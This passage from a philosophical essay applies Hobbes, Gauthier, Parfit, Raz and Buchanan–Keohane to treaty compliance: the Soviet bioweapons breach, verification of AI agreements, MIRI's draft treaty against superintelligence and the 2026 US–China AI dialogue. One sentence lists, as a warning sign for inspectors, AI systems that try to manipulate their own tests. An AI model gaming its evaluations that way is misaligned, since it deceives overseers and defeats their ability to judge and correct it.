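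These beliefs help explain the Soviet breach, but they are a poor excuse for it. People who build forbidden weapons have an obvious interest in believing that their enemy does the same. Even if the Soviet government sincerely believed the Americans were cheating, it could have complained or withdrawn from the Convention. Instead it stayed in and lied, which suggests that its officials expected others to condemn the programme, though they may not have condemned it themselves.

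### The Foole's question

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes states as a law of nature that people must keep their covenants, then presents an objection from a character called the Foole. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) quotes the passage. The Foole says in his heart that "there is no such thing as justice". He accepts that people make covenants and that breaking one may be called injustice. But he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, since reason tells everyone to seek their own good, especially when the gain is so large that the cheat no longer needs to fear other people's blame or power.

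Hobbes replies that people should judge an act by what the person acting could foresee, so a reckless gamble is unreasonable even if it happens to succeed. He adds that nobody can survive alone where there is no common power, so everyone needs allies. Someone who thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can find a place among them only through their mistake. He can't reasonably count on that mistake, and he will die if they throw him out.

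This answer works against a careless cheat, but the Foole keeps his reasoning to himself, and a cheat who hides well can count on other people's mistakes. Nine years after the outbreak, Soviet doctors had half persuaded some of the best-informed scientists in America of their account of it. The Soviet Union was also too powerful for anyone to exclude. The American government had suspected it of breaking the Convention since at least 1980, yet Reagan still negotiated with Gorbachev because each needed the other's restraint on nuclear weapons.

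Hobbes's other remedy was a sovereign strong enough to punish cheats, but rival states have no sovereign above them. Uzan-Milofsky calls this remedy a political answer to the Foole. David Gauthier, the Canadian philosopher who read Hobbes's laws of nature as rules of prudence, looked for a moral answer.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier's lectures *The Incompleat Egoist*, in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, include a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each show heads or tails without consulting. If both show heads, each wins $2, and if both show tails, each wins $1. If only one shows heads, that player loses $3 and the other wins $3. Each does better by showing tails whatever the other does, so two egoists win $1 each when they could have won $2 each.

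In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argues that an egoist who makes the most of every situation still loses opportunities, because people who can see what he is like will not cooperate with him. Gauthier recommends becoming a constrained maximiser, who keeps a fair bargain with anyone she expects to keep it too, even if she would gain by cheating. With everyone else she looks after her own interests, which makes her hard to exploit.

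Gauthier imagines someone who knows she will face such a choice only once in her life, so her reason for restraint can't be that she wants a good reputation. If she and the other player can read each other, she still does better by being the sort of person who cooperates. This argument goes further than Hobbes's warning about losing allies, and further than Rawls's prudent states, which keep treaties partly because they want others to think well of them.

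She also requires the bargain to be roughly fair and to start from a position that neither party reached by force or fraud. If Arvia signed a treaty because Belmark threatened to wreck its laboratories, Hobbes would hold Arvia to it, but Gauthier's player would not feel bound by it.

### How well the players must read each other

In an early version of the theory, Gauthier wrote as if people's dispositions were transparent. After the British philosopher Derek Parfit objected, Gauthier assumed only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can read their dispositions fairly well but sometimes make mistakes. He then worked out how many mistakes there can be before a player no longer benefits from being constrained.

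Put the results on a scale where cheating a cooperator is worth 1 and being cheated is worth 0. Call the result of no cooperation u and the result of mutual cooperation u′, with u′ greater than u. (In the coin game, −$3 becomes 0 and $3 becomes 1, so u is about 0.67 and u′ about 0.83.)

Let r be the share of players who are constrained. When two constrained players meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained player meets a cheat, the cheat exploits her with probability q. In every other case nobody cooperates and each player gets u.

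A constrained player can therefore count on u, with two adjustments. She gains u′ − u whenever she meets another constrained player and they recognise each other, which has probability rp. She loses u whenever a cheat exploits her, which has probability (1 − r)q. Her expected result is

u + rp(u′ − u) − (1 − r)qu.

A cheat also starts from u, and gains 1 − u whenever he exploits a constrained player. His expected result is

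u + rq(1 − u).

She does better than he does if

rp(u′ − u) > rq(1 − u) + (1 − r)qu.

Dividing both sides by rq(u′ − u) gives

p/q > (1 − u)/(u′ − u) + (1 − r)u/(r(u′ − u)).

Gauthier reaches the same condition in chapter VI of *Morals by Agreement*, with slightly different symbols. In his example, u is 1/3, u′ is 2/3 and half the players are constrained, so p/q has to exceed 3. Constrained players do better if they cooperate in two-thirds of their meetings with each other and avoid exploitation in four-fifths of their meetings with cheats, because p/q is then 2/3 divided by 1/5, or about 3.3.

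The fraction (1 − u)/(u′ − u) is the gain from cheating divided by the gain from cooperating. It is always more than 1, so constrained players must recognise each other more often than cheats exploit them. The rest of the condition measures the danger of meeting cheats and shrinks as r rises.

The table shows two situations in which half the players are constrained. The last two columns assume p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, a ratio of 4.

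| Situation | u | u′ | p/q must exceed | Constrained player expects | Cheat expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to cooperate is nearly as bad as being cheated | 0.1 | 0.8 | About 1.4 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Cooperation adds little | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The same ability to detect cheating is more than enough in one situation and far too little in the other. When r is 0.5, the condition reduces to 1/(u′ − u), so only the benefit of cooperating matters.

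More generally, lowering u while u′ stays the same always lowers the ratio that the players need. A worse alternative makes cooperation more valuable. It also means a constrained player loses less if someone cheats her, because she would have done badly anyway. A worse alternative makes cheating more tempting too, but never by enough to cancel the other two effects.

This is encouraging for a survival pact. If both states think an unrestrained race would probably end in disaster, they can accept a treaty with fairly imperfect inspections. This holds only if they fear the race itself, not just losing it. Suppose Arvia's leaders think the catastrophe would be Belmark winning. Then being cheated is the worst result, while an open race gives Arvia a decent chance of winning, so u is high and Arvia needs much better inspections.

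Biological weapons were probably closer to the table's second row. Each superpower could deter an attack with its nuclear weapons, so a world without the Convention would not have been much worse for either. They needed excellent evidence about each other and had very little. The Americans could not confirm the Soviet breach until 13 years after the outbreak, so q was high. The Soviet officials who disbelieved Nixon failed to recognise a country that had disarmed, so p was low too.

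### Checking an AI agreement

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification as a way to make one party more confident that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. In Gauthier's terms, verification should lower q by catching cheats and raise p by clearing states that comply.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 interviews with experts, proposes six layers of checks on large-scale AI work. Some rely on security features inside AI chips or on monitoring devices attached to them. Others rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers are meant to cover each other's weak points without adding new ones. When the proposal appeared, much of the equipment did not exist or had not been seriously tested.

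A hypothetical example illustrates why the combination matters. Suppose each check misses a cheating state half the time and wrongly accuses an honest state 5 per cent of the time, and any accusation ends cooperation.

| Checks | p: both honest states pass | q: a cheat passes | p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| Six, fully independent | 0.54 | 0.016 | About 35 |
| Six, with a 10 per cent chance that one trick defeats them all | 0.54 | 0.11 | About 4.7 |

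A single mediocre check is enough where the required ratio is 1.4. Where the ratio is 10, six checks are enough if they are independent, but not if a secret data centre could evade them all together. With six checks, false alarms would mean that two honest states both pass only about half the time, so a sensible treaty would respond to an alarm with a closer look before anyone resumed the race.

Scher and Thiergart think that, given enough political will, physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technology that is not ready. They may be right, but that political will is hard to find. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated over an inspection system from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. An authoritarian government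 would also object if it worried about what inspectors might learn about its police.

AI should be easier to check than germs in one respect, because training the largest AI systems takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, while a small laboratory can grow anthrax. But AI inspectors may have much less time. Taking 13 years to establish that a state had secretly built a dangerous system would be too long.

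Wagman suggests acting on early signs instead, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, unusual chip use, or systems that try to manipulate their own tests. States would agree in advance which steps to slow or pause when these signs appear. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and penalized heavily enough that states do better by complying. Such penalties would work on the Foole as well as on Gauthier's player. A state's disposition to keep its word matters most for violations that inspectors would probably miss.

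Gauthier's formula also fits states less well than a crowd of individuals. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that it applies only to a single actor joining a population of simple rule-followers. With only two calculating rivals, there is no population, so r can only be Arvia's estimate of the chance that Belmark is constrained. Belmark's conduct may in turn depend on what it thinks that estimate is.

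A treaty with many members has a different problem. Uzan-Milofsky imagines athletes who agree not to take steroids. If one of them suspects a competitor, he can't take the drug against that competitor alone, because he runs against all of them. Arvia likewise can't build a forbidden AI system against only one suspected cheat. Unless the honest members can exclude a cheat, one suspect may be enough to end the agreement.

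### Dispositions that a state can fake or drop

The Foole could respond by pretending to be a constrained maximiser. Gauthier answers in the Tanner lectures that the pretence may fail because others see through it or because the psychological strain is too great. This argument is more convincing for people than for governments. Belmark can send diplomats who don't know about the secret laboratory and sincerely believe that their country is keeping the treaty.

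Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, points out that seeming trustworthy while remaining self-interested would be best of all. Gauthier later dropped his claim that people cannot deceive each other, but argued that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely would still outweigh the drawbacks. Parfit asks what those benefits are if insincere promises work just as well.

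Parfit also denies that it is always rational to act on a disposition that was worth acquiring. Suppose two people who can read each other's intentions are stranded on a desert island. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The other makes himself into someone who ignores threats, so that there is no point in threatening him. But in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit argues that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but would be irrational to die over a coconut. Similarly, Arvia may have been wise to become a state that keeps its promises, yet have no self-interested reason to keep one that it could safely break.

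Gauthier at first accepted that the threat-ignorer should refuse, but later held that people need not stick to a disposition once they know it has made their lives worse. Parfit thinks that even the revised view cannot rescue the argument about promises. At most, he says, it shows that being trustworthy benefits people while they are negotiating.

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, makes the related objection that it is rational to drop a disposition once it has won the other side's cooperation. The problem is clearest when the other side acts first, as the United States did with biological weapons. The Americans had destroyed their stockpile by the time the Convention took effect, and nothing the Soviet Union did afterwards could undo that.

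According to MacIntosh, a disposition to cooperate could be a mechanism that makes the player cooperate whatever she wants at the time, but then she is not choosing freely. It could instead be a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference, but then she is doing what she most wants and is not constraining herself. MacIntosh thinks the preference fits Gauthier's theory better.

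The mechanism may be more useful for states. Arvia could pass a law that only a large majority can repeal, give an independent regulator control over its biggest data centres, or dismantle equipment that would take years to replace. Belmark can see some of these steps, so it doesn't have to guess at Arvia's intentions. It also has little reason to care whether a government constrained this way is acting rationally when it complies, though a philosopher may doubt that it is.

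Scientists' preferences matter too. A scientist who thinks germ warfare is vile may refuse to work on it or tell someone about it, which is one reason to include whistleblowers in a system of checks. But a government that wants to cheat can look for scientists who feel differently, or tell its scientists that the enemy is doing the same, which Alibekov and his colleagues believed.

### Whether a rational commitment is an obligation

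Even if Gauthier is right that Belmark's interests give it a reason to become a state that keeps fair bargains, Belmark does not obviously owe Arvia anything. If Arvia discovers that Belmark has a secret laboratory, it will complain that Belmark has wronged it, but Gauthier's theory seems to show only that Belmark chose a poor policy.

Gauthier would say that this asks for too much. He thought morality consists of the constraints that rational people would agree to for mutual benefit, and he rejected moral demands they would have no reason to accept. On his view, someone who has become a constrained maximiser no longer weighs each promise against what she could gain by breaking it, which is much of what people ordinarily mean by taking an obligation seriously.

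But Parfit's example is also awkward for this reply. A disposition to carry out terrible threats can serve a person's interests, yet hardly anyone thinks there is a duty to carry them out. Gauthier can answer that threats are not fair bargains, but this answer relies heavily on fairness, which Uzan-Milofsky argues he assumed from the start instead of deriving it from self-interest. If she is right, his calculation helps explain why a self-interested state might accept a moral rule, but the rule's moral force comes from somewhere else.

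A bargain for mutual benefit, like Hart's minimum content of natural law, can leave out people who have nothing to offer. The Convention's preamble covers them because it condemns biological weapons whoever the victims are. The people downwind of Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk had no part in the bargain between the two governments, but the preamble gives a reason to object to what happened there that does not depend on any promise to Washington.

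## A draft treaty against superintelligence: Raz on authority

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt AI development well short of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Governments would have to ask permission for their research, whereas members of the Biological Weapons Convention decide for themselves whether theirs is peaceful. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), so the draft has no official standing, and they admit that governments lack the political will for it.

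The draft is close to a pure survival pact. In the preamble, the parties say they are alarmed by the prospect of "the deaths of all people". They mention AI's benefits but no rights or political values.

### What the draft forbids

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, so their draft treaty limits the computing used in training, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

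| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developers report it in advance, use only listed techniques, and need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| More than 10²³ of further training on an existing system | Forbidden |

Developers had already passed the upper limit by 2025. Training the Chinese system DeepSeek-R1, for instance, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing systems, but owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. A cluster of that size takes about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

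These limits would not hold for long on their own, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take fewer than 10²² within five years, and its developers would not have to report it.

The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to forbid. Members would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing forbidden research. Research on narrow uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain unrestricted.

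### Who decides

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, test AI systems and adjust the technical limits. Its director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Either Council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

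Scher and colleagues hope nearly every other country would join, but those countries would have little say. They could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, while the Council could amend the agreement without their consent.

The vetoes also protect the two strongest members from the rules. Declared data centres would be monitored continuously, but a surprise inspection of a suspected secret site would need the Council's consensus, so either member could block one on its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

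Any member could still act alone. If it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, it could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the facilities. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards. Members could also use these powers against countries that never joined. Between Washington and Beijing, the draft is therefore fairly close to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because each rival would judge for itself whether the other was trying to build superintelligence.

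A member could leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 used the same phrase with six months' notice. But a state leaving the AI agreement would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. For the United States, this would mean giving up much of its computing industry, so the right to leave would be of little use.

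### Revisions and responses

An earlier version, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave more of the work to a central agency. The November text leaves most of the checking to the American and Chinese governments. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same thresholds. The largest gap is still the list of forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also from MIRI, discusses how to check that scientists comply but leaves open what they may not study.

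Some of the responses concern timing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rivals. As computing power grows, a side that cheats needs less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, so the other side has less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation can be sustained for only 18.9 months. Verified safety research on both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. These figures depend on the example, but they are far shorter than the decades Scher and colleagues have in mind. The draft partly addresses this by letting the Council cap chip production.

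*The Closing Window* (2026) adds that once dangerous systems exist, inspectors would have to watch how people use AI as well as how they train it. Scher and colleagues thought that the systems of August 2025 could do little to advance AI research. This is harder to assume now that coding agents do so much AI engineering.

Others doubt that the draft treaty is the right remedy. The draft grew out of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by two of MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book argues much more fully that the danger is real than that a treaty is needed, or needed now. In a rival plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040 but leave researchers freer to share ideas. A defender of that plan argued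 that limits on such sharing would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

### Raz's service conception

The draft would let officials overrule a government about its own laboratories. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could justify such a power, and in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) he describes the problem as how anyone can be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, which he calls the service conception, is that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. He first set it out fully in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

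The main part of Raz's account is the normal justification thesis. Someone has authority over you if you would probably do better at following the reasons that already apply to you by accepting their directives as binding than by working out for yourself what to do. A mountain guide meets this test for a climber who wants to live, at least when deciding whether to turn back.

Raz also requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it for yourself (the independence condition). A friend might choose a better husband for you than you would, but most people have good reason to make that choice themselves, even if they choose badly.

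In Raz's view, a legitimate directive replaces the reasons that the authority was supposed to weigh. His example is two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. If the loser reconsiders the same arguments and acts on his own conclusion, the arbitration was pointless. He also cannot treat the decision as one more argument to weigh, because it already reflects the others and he would be counting them twice.

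So a directive can bind even when it is mistaken. Raz left open whether *clear* mistakes are an exception, and pointed out that a clear mistake need not be a large one. In a long sum, a wrong last digit may be obvious at a glance, while an error of several thousand may be found only by adding everything up again. People who had to repeat the whole calculation before obeying would gain nothing from an authority.

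### A training run that Arvia's experts think safe

Suppose Arvia and Belmark have joined an agreement like the draft. A laboratory in Arvia wants to train a system using 5 × 10²³ operations. Arvia's experts think this is safe, but the treaty body forbids it. Whether Arvia should defer depends on why the body's judgement might serve Arvia better than its own.

The body may know more, since it sees test results from every member. Suppose that in disputes like this one Arvia's experts are right nine times out of ten, that giving up a safe run is a loss of 3 units for Arvia, and that a catastrophe is a loss of 100. Going ahead has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, while obeying has an expected loss of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Arvia should defer even though its experts are usually right, because they cannot tell which cases they have got wrong.

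If they were right 98 times out of 100, going ahead would lead to a loss of 2 and obeying to a loss of about 2.9, so the body's expertise would no longer be enough to justify its authority over them. Similarly, Raz argued that a government may have authority over most people on drug safety, but perhaps not over an expert pharmacologist.

Arvia may have to defer for the sake of coordination even if its experts are certainly right, because Belmark cannot tell that they are. If Belmark sees Arvia start a forbidden run, it may hurry into one of its own. If that run carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, Arvia would expect to lose 10 for a project worth 3. A common limit is useful because both sides can check whether it is being kept, even if a slightly higher limit would have been just as safe. But this reason to defer no longer holds if Belmark is already cheating, since Arvia's obedience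 would not restrain it. Raz accepted that nobody can coordinate people who ignore them, so an authority of this kind needs some actual power.

Arvia also has reason to distrust its own judgement. Its experts may hope for jobs at the laboratory, or its ministers may already have announced the new system. Raz thought an authority can be justified because it is less open to bias and temptation than its subjects are. But the draft gives part of the decision to a rival, Belmark, whose inspector gains from delaying Arvia's laboratories. His approval is therefore good evidence that a run is safe, but his refusal is much weaker evidence that it is dangerous. Arvia should take a refusal more seriously if the technical body's staff or Arvia's own inspector agrees with it.

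These grounds can conflict. Arvia may rightly suspect that a refusal was biased and still have to obey it, because going ahead would end an agreement it needs. If most refusals were biased, though, Arvia would have to ask whether it still needed the agreement.

When Arvia should defer, its experts should still send their report to the treaty body before it decides, and they can ask it to reconsider if they find something new. On Raz's account, once the body has decided, the government should not use the same report as a reason to disobey.

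### How much authority survival can support

The normal justification thesis does not require the subject's reasons to be moral. The climber's wish to live is enough to give the guide authority. A government's prudential reason to avoid a catastrophe can likewise give a treaty body authority over dangerous training runs, without any agreement about democracy or rights.

This authority covers only the decisions that the body makes better than those it governs would. Being good at spotting dangerous systems would not entitle it to decide which country gets the profits from safe ones. The draft's research rules are a harder case, because the technical body could change the definition of restricted research over time. An order to stop a particular experiment might well satisfy Raz's test, but a broad ban on teaching certain mathematics would be much harder to defend.

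Self-interest also limits the argument. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. This is plainly right if disaster is likely, but "could" also covers small risks that a government might accept for a large gain. In the earlier example without inspectors, a forbidden training run carried an expected loss of 5 for Arvia and a gain of 8. If only Arvia's interests count, obeying a ban would make it worse off, so the treaty body would have no authority over that run.

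The answer changes if Belmark's people also count, because the total expected loss is then 10. Raz's thesis covers every reason that applies to a subject, including moral reasons that the subject ignores. The ban could therefore bind Arvia's government even if that government doesn't care about Belmark. Prudence alone would be enough to bind it only if the danger to Arvia were greater. Scher and colleagues ask readers to consider a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and at that level Arvia's own expected loss would be 10.

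Penalties might also keep Arvia in the agreement. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that governments publicly agree to punish a defector by more than it gained. But a threat can work whether or not the person making it has any authority, and this one would be hard to carry out against a state whose new system had made it too strong to punish.

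### Whose reasons count

Raz wrote mainly about individuals and their governments. In *The Legitimacy of International Law* (2010), the legal philosopher John Tasioulas applies Raz's test to states. He accepts that one rule may bind some states but not others, depending on how well each would do without it. A powerful state can therefore always excuse itself by claiming that its own experts are better. This excuse is weaker when a rule's authority rests on the need for coordination, because a powerful state usually has the most influence on whether others hold back.

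A state's reasons are also unclear. In the earlier example, full inspections made a catastrophe less likely but left Belmark's regime in more danger overall. The inspectors may have no authority in Belmark if the rulers' wish to stay in power counts as one of its reasons, but the case for their authority is strong if only the people's reasons count.

Samantha Besson, a Swiss international lawyer, supports the second answer in *The Authority of International Law: Lifting the State Veil* (2009). She looks past states to the individuals whom international law ultimately serves. The service conception also supports this answer. If Belmark's government has authority only because it helps its people follow their own reasons, it can hardly cite its leaders' careers as a reason to turn inspectors away.

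But people's reasons differ too. Someone with a fatal illness might have a strong prudential reason to want a risky system that could find a cure, while her neighbour has none. Cyr (2015) adds, in *Functional and Existential Authorities*, that individuals belong to several collective bodies at once. An Arvian engineer has reasons as a citizen, as an employee and as someone who would die in a global disaster. Raz allows authority to vary from person to person, but a treaty body has to give one answer about each run. It can reasonably put the common danger first, though the patient may then fairly complain that the rule does not serve her.

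### Whether good decisions are enough

Consent plays a small part in Raz's theory. A government's signature on a treaty may strengthen an authority that already works well, but it cannot make an incompetent inspectorate legitimate. A competent inspectorate might have authority even over a country that never signed.

The draft's military powers need not be a form of authority. Raz gives the example of someone who knocks out people who have a dangerous disease and locks them up to protect the public. That may be justified, but it isn't an exercise of authority over them, because they aren't told to do anything. An airstrike on a non-member's data centre would be similar. Whoever orders it would have to show that it is necessary and proportionate, even if the treaty body had a perfect record.

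Scott Hershovitz, an American legal philosopher, thinks Raz pays too little attention to how authorities make decisions. He argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (2003) that a government's legitimacy depends on its procedures as well as its results. Two treaty bodies might be equally good at spotting dangerous runs, with one answering to Arvia and Belmark alone and the other to all its members. Under the normal justification thesis they are equally legitimate, but a smaller country would have good reason to prefer the second.

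In *The Role of Authority* (2011), Hershovitz adds that being able to do an authority's job well does not give anyone the job. A retired judge in the public gallery may be wiser than the judge on the bench, but she can't sentence anybody. Raz's defenders can reply that fair procedures often lead to better decisions, and that the independence condition protects matters a people should decide for itself. These replies help, but they do not show why a treaty's members should have no vote on a matter they all agree an international body must decide.

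The American philosopher Stephen Darwall makes a different objection in *Authority and Reasons* (2010). You might save more for retirement by doing whatever a financial expert told you, but that would not give her the right to demand your obedience or hold you to account. By the same reasoning, Arvia might be foolish to ignore the treaty body, but it would not necessarily be wronging that body.

One answer is that people should manage their own money even if they do it badly, so the expert fails the independence condition. Arvia's case differs because its mistakes could kill people elsewhere. Those people have standing to complain, and so does Belmark if it gave up its own training runs in return. But their complaint rests on the danger to them or on Arvia's promise, and only partly on the quality of the treaty body's decisions.

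Raz emphasised in 2006 that an authority's subjects must be able to find out that it meets the conditions, and the draft has particular trouble with this requirement. The technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, while other members might get only a summary of its test results. The states best able to check the body's judgement would therefore be the two that could veto it. Giving other members seats on the Council and access to the data would help, but Scher and colleagues kept the Council small so that it could act quickly, and each additional government with access to the data could leak a dangerous method.

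## The 2026 US–China AI dialogue: a standard for international institutions

During 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. They have not set up anything like the treaty body in MIRI's draft, which could forbid a laboratory from training an AI system. Talks need little justification, but they could grow into an institution that makes rules. In 2006 the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for judging when an international institution has the right to make rules.

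### From Beijing to Washington

The talks drew little notice at first. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promised a relationship of "strategic stability". Neither government's summary explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Bessent wanted a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors, and that a Chinese spokesman confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue".

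An earlier meeting between the two governments, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Washington sent mainly technical experts, while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander think this mismatch made the conversation drift into politics and trade.

On 20 September 2026, Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency reported only that they had discussed issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). The United States left chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry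 later called the meeting the first AI dialogue and described it as part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Trump and Xi endorsed the idea in Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in November at the latest, and a channel for incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

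Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, which Newsroom America summarises in *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

| Subject | Status | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Agreed | To discuss risks and benefits | The same |
| Incident channel | Agreed, without details | Prompt alerts about serious incidents involving either country's models | A channel for AI incidents |
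| Testing before release | An American expectation | The two sides will exchange best practices | Not in the public summary |
| Human judgement | An American expectation | The two sides will exchange best practices for keeping it in command | Not in the public summary, though Xi has called for human control |

A week later, neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also noted that they had not announced a date for the November exchange. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, reached their understanding on military decisions that use AI there. It is unclear whether the dialogue also took place that month.

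### What the two sides want from it

In New York, Bessent said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", and more transparency between the two leading AI powers. By November he was describing the aim as guarding against shared risks and preventing misunderstanding. Beijing has called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). That phrase could refer equally to safety or to access to technology.

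Some American supporters give a more competitive reason. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former officials argue that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Senator Richard Blumenthal, by contrast, told Semafor in May that a channel would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Each side may therefore suspect, perhaps with some justification, that the other is using safety talks to collect intelligence.

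Chinese state television published its own conditions before the New York meeting. It wanted the two governments to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and it wanted Washington to show that any rules would also bind American companies. It suggested that the United States first subject companies such as Anthropic to outside audits. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) considers the first condition a sensible starting point. It argues that the talks require mutual self-interest rather than trust, since the Communist Party has its own reasons to fear uncontrolled AI.

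The report also wanted the governments to discuss slowing the most advanced AI development. Bessent had ruled out a pause on 8 September, saying China would not pause. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said they value AI for global competition.

MacCarthy and Schonander think the dialogue should not try to settle this. They want a "rigidly non-regulatory" exchange in which experts compare tests and safeguards and the two sides don't trade concessions. Their model is the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons, which each government had its own reasons to honour whatever the other did. Such an exchange would hardly be a pact, so it would need very little legitimacy.

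### Why signatures are not enough

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Buchanan and Keohane discuss bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. They too define legitimacy as the right to rule, and they say an institution rules if it makes rules and penalizes those who break them or rewards those who follow them.

They wanted a standard that was easier to meet than full justice. People disagree about what justice requires, and supporting only fully just institutions would mean losing many useful ones. But the standard had to require more than mutual advantage. A state that gains from an institution this year may not gain next year, and legitimacy is supposed to give it a reason to cooperate anyway.

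Buchanan and Keohane give several reasons why state consent, the traditional test of an international institution's legitimacy, is not enough on its own. Many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own people, so it is hard to see how their consent could give anyone else a right to rule those people. Weak states often consent because a stronger state has made the consequences of refusing too severe. Even an elected government's consent carries less weight as officials make decisions that voters did not foresee.

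Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that a global institution must be democratic in the way a good national government is, because they think this is out of reach for now. Besides delegates who vote, democracy needs a public whose members see themselves as governing together, working courts, a free press and protection for minorities. The world as a whole has no such arrangement, so if legitimacy required it, no international institution would be legitimate.

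Still, they give democratic states a special role. A legitimate institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states, because their voters can criticise the institution and, if necessary, make their governments leave it. This consent isn't sufficient, because it does little for people who live under other kinds of government, and voters seldom follow what international officials do.

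### The three tests and the demand for information

Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard of minimal moral acceptability, an institution must not persistently commit serious injustices, above all violations of the least controversial human rights, such as the right to physical security. An inspectorate that identified whistleblowers to a government that jails them would fail this test even if it prevented accidents.

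An institution meets the test of comparative benefit if it does something valuable that no feasible alternative would do better. It need not be the best imaginable. But even if it is better than having none, it loses some of its claim to support when a clearly better institution is within reach and the burden of switching is reasonable.

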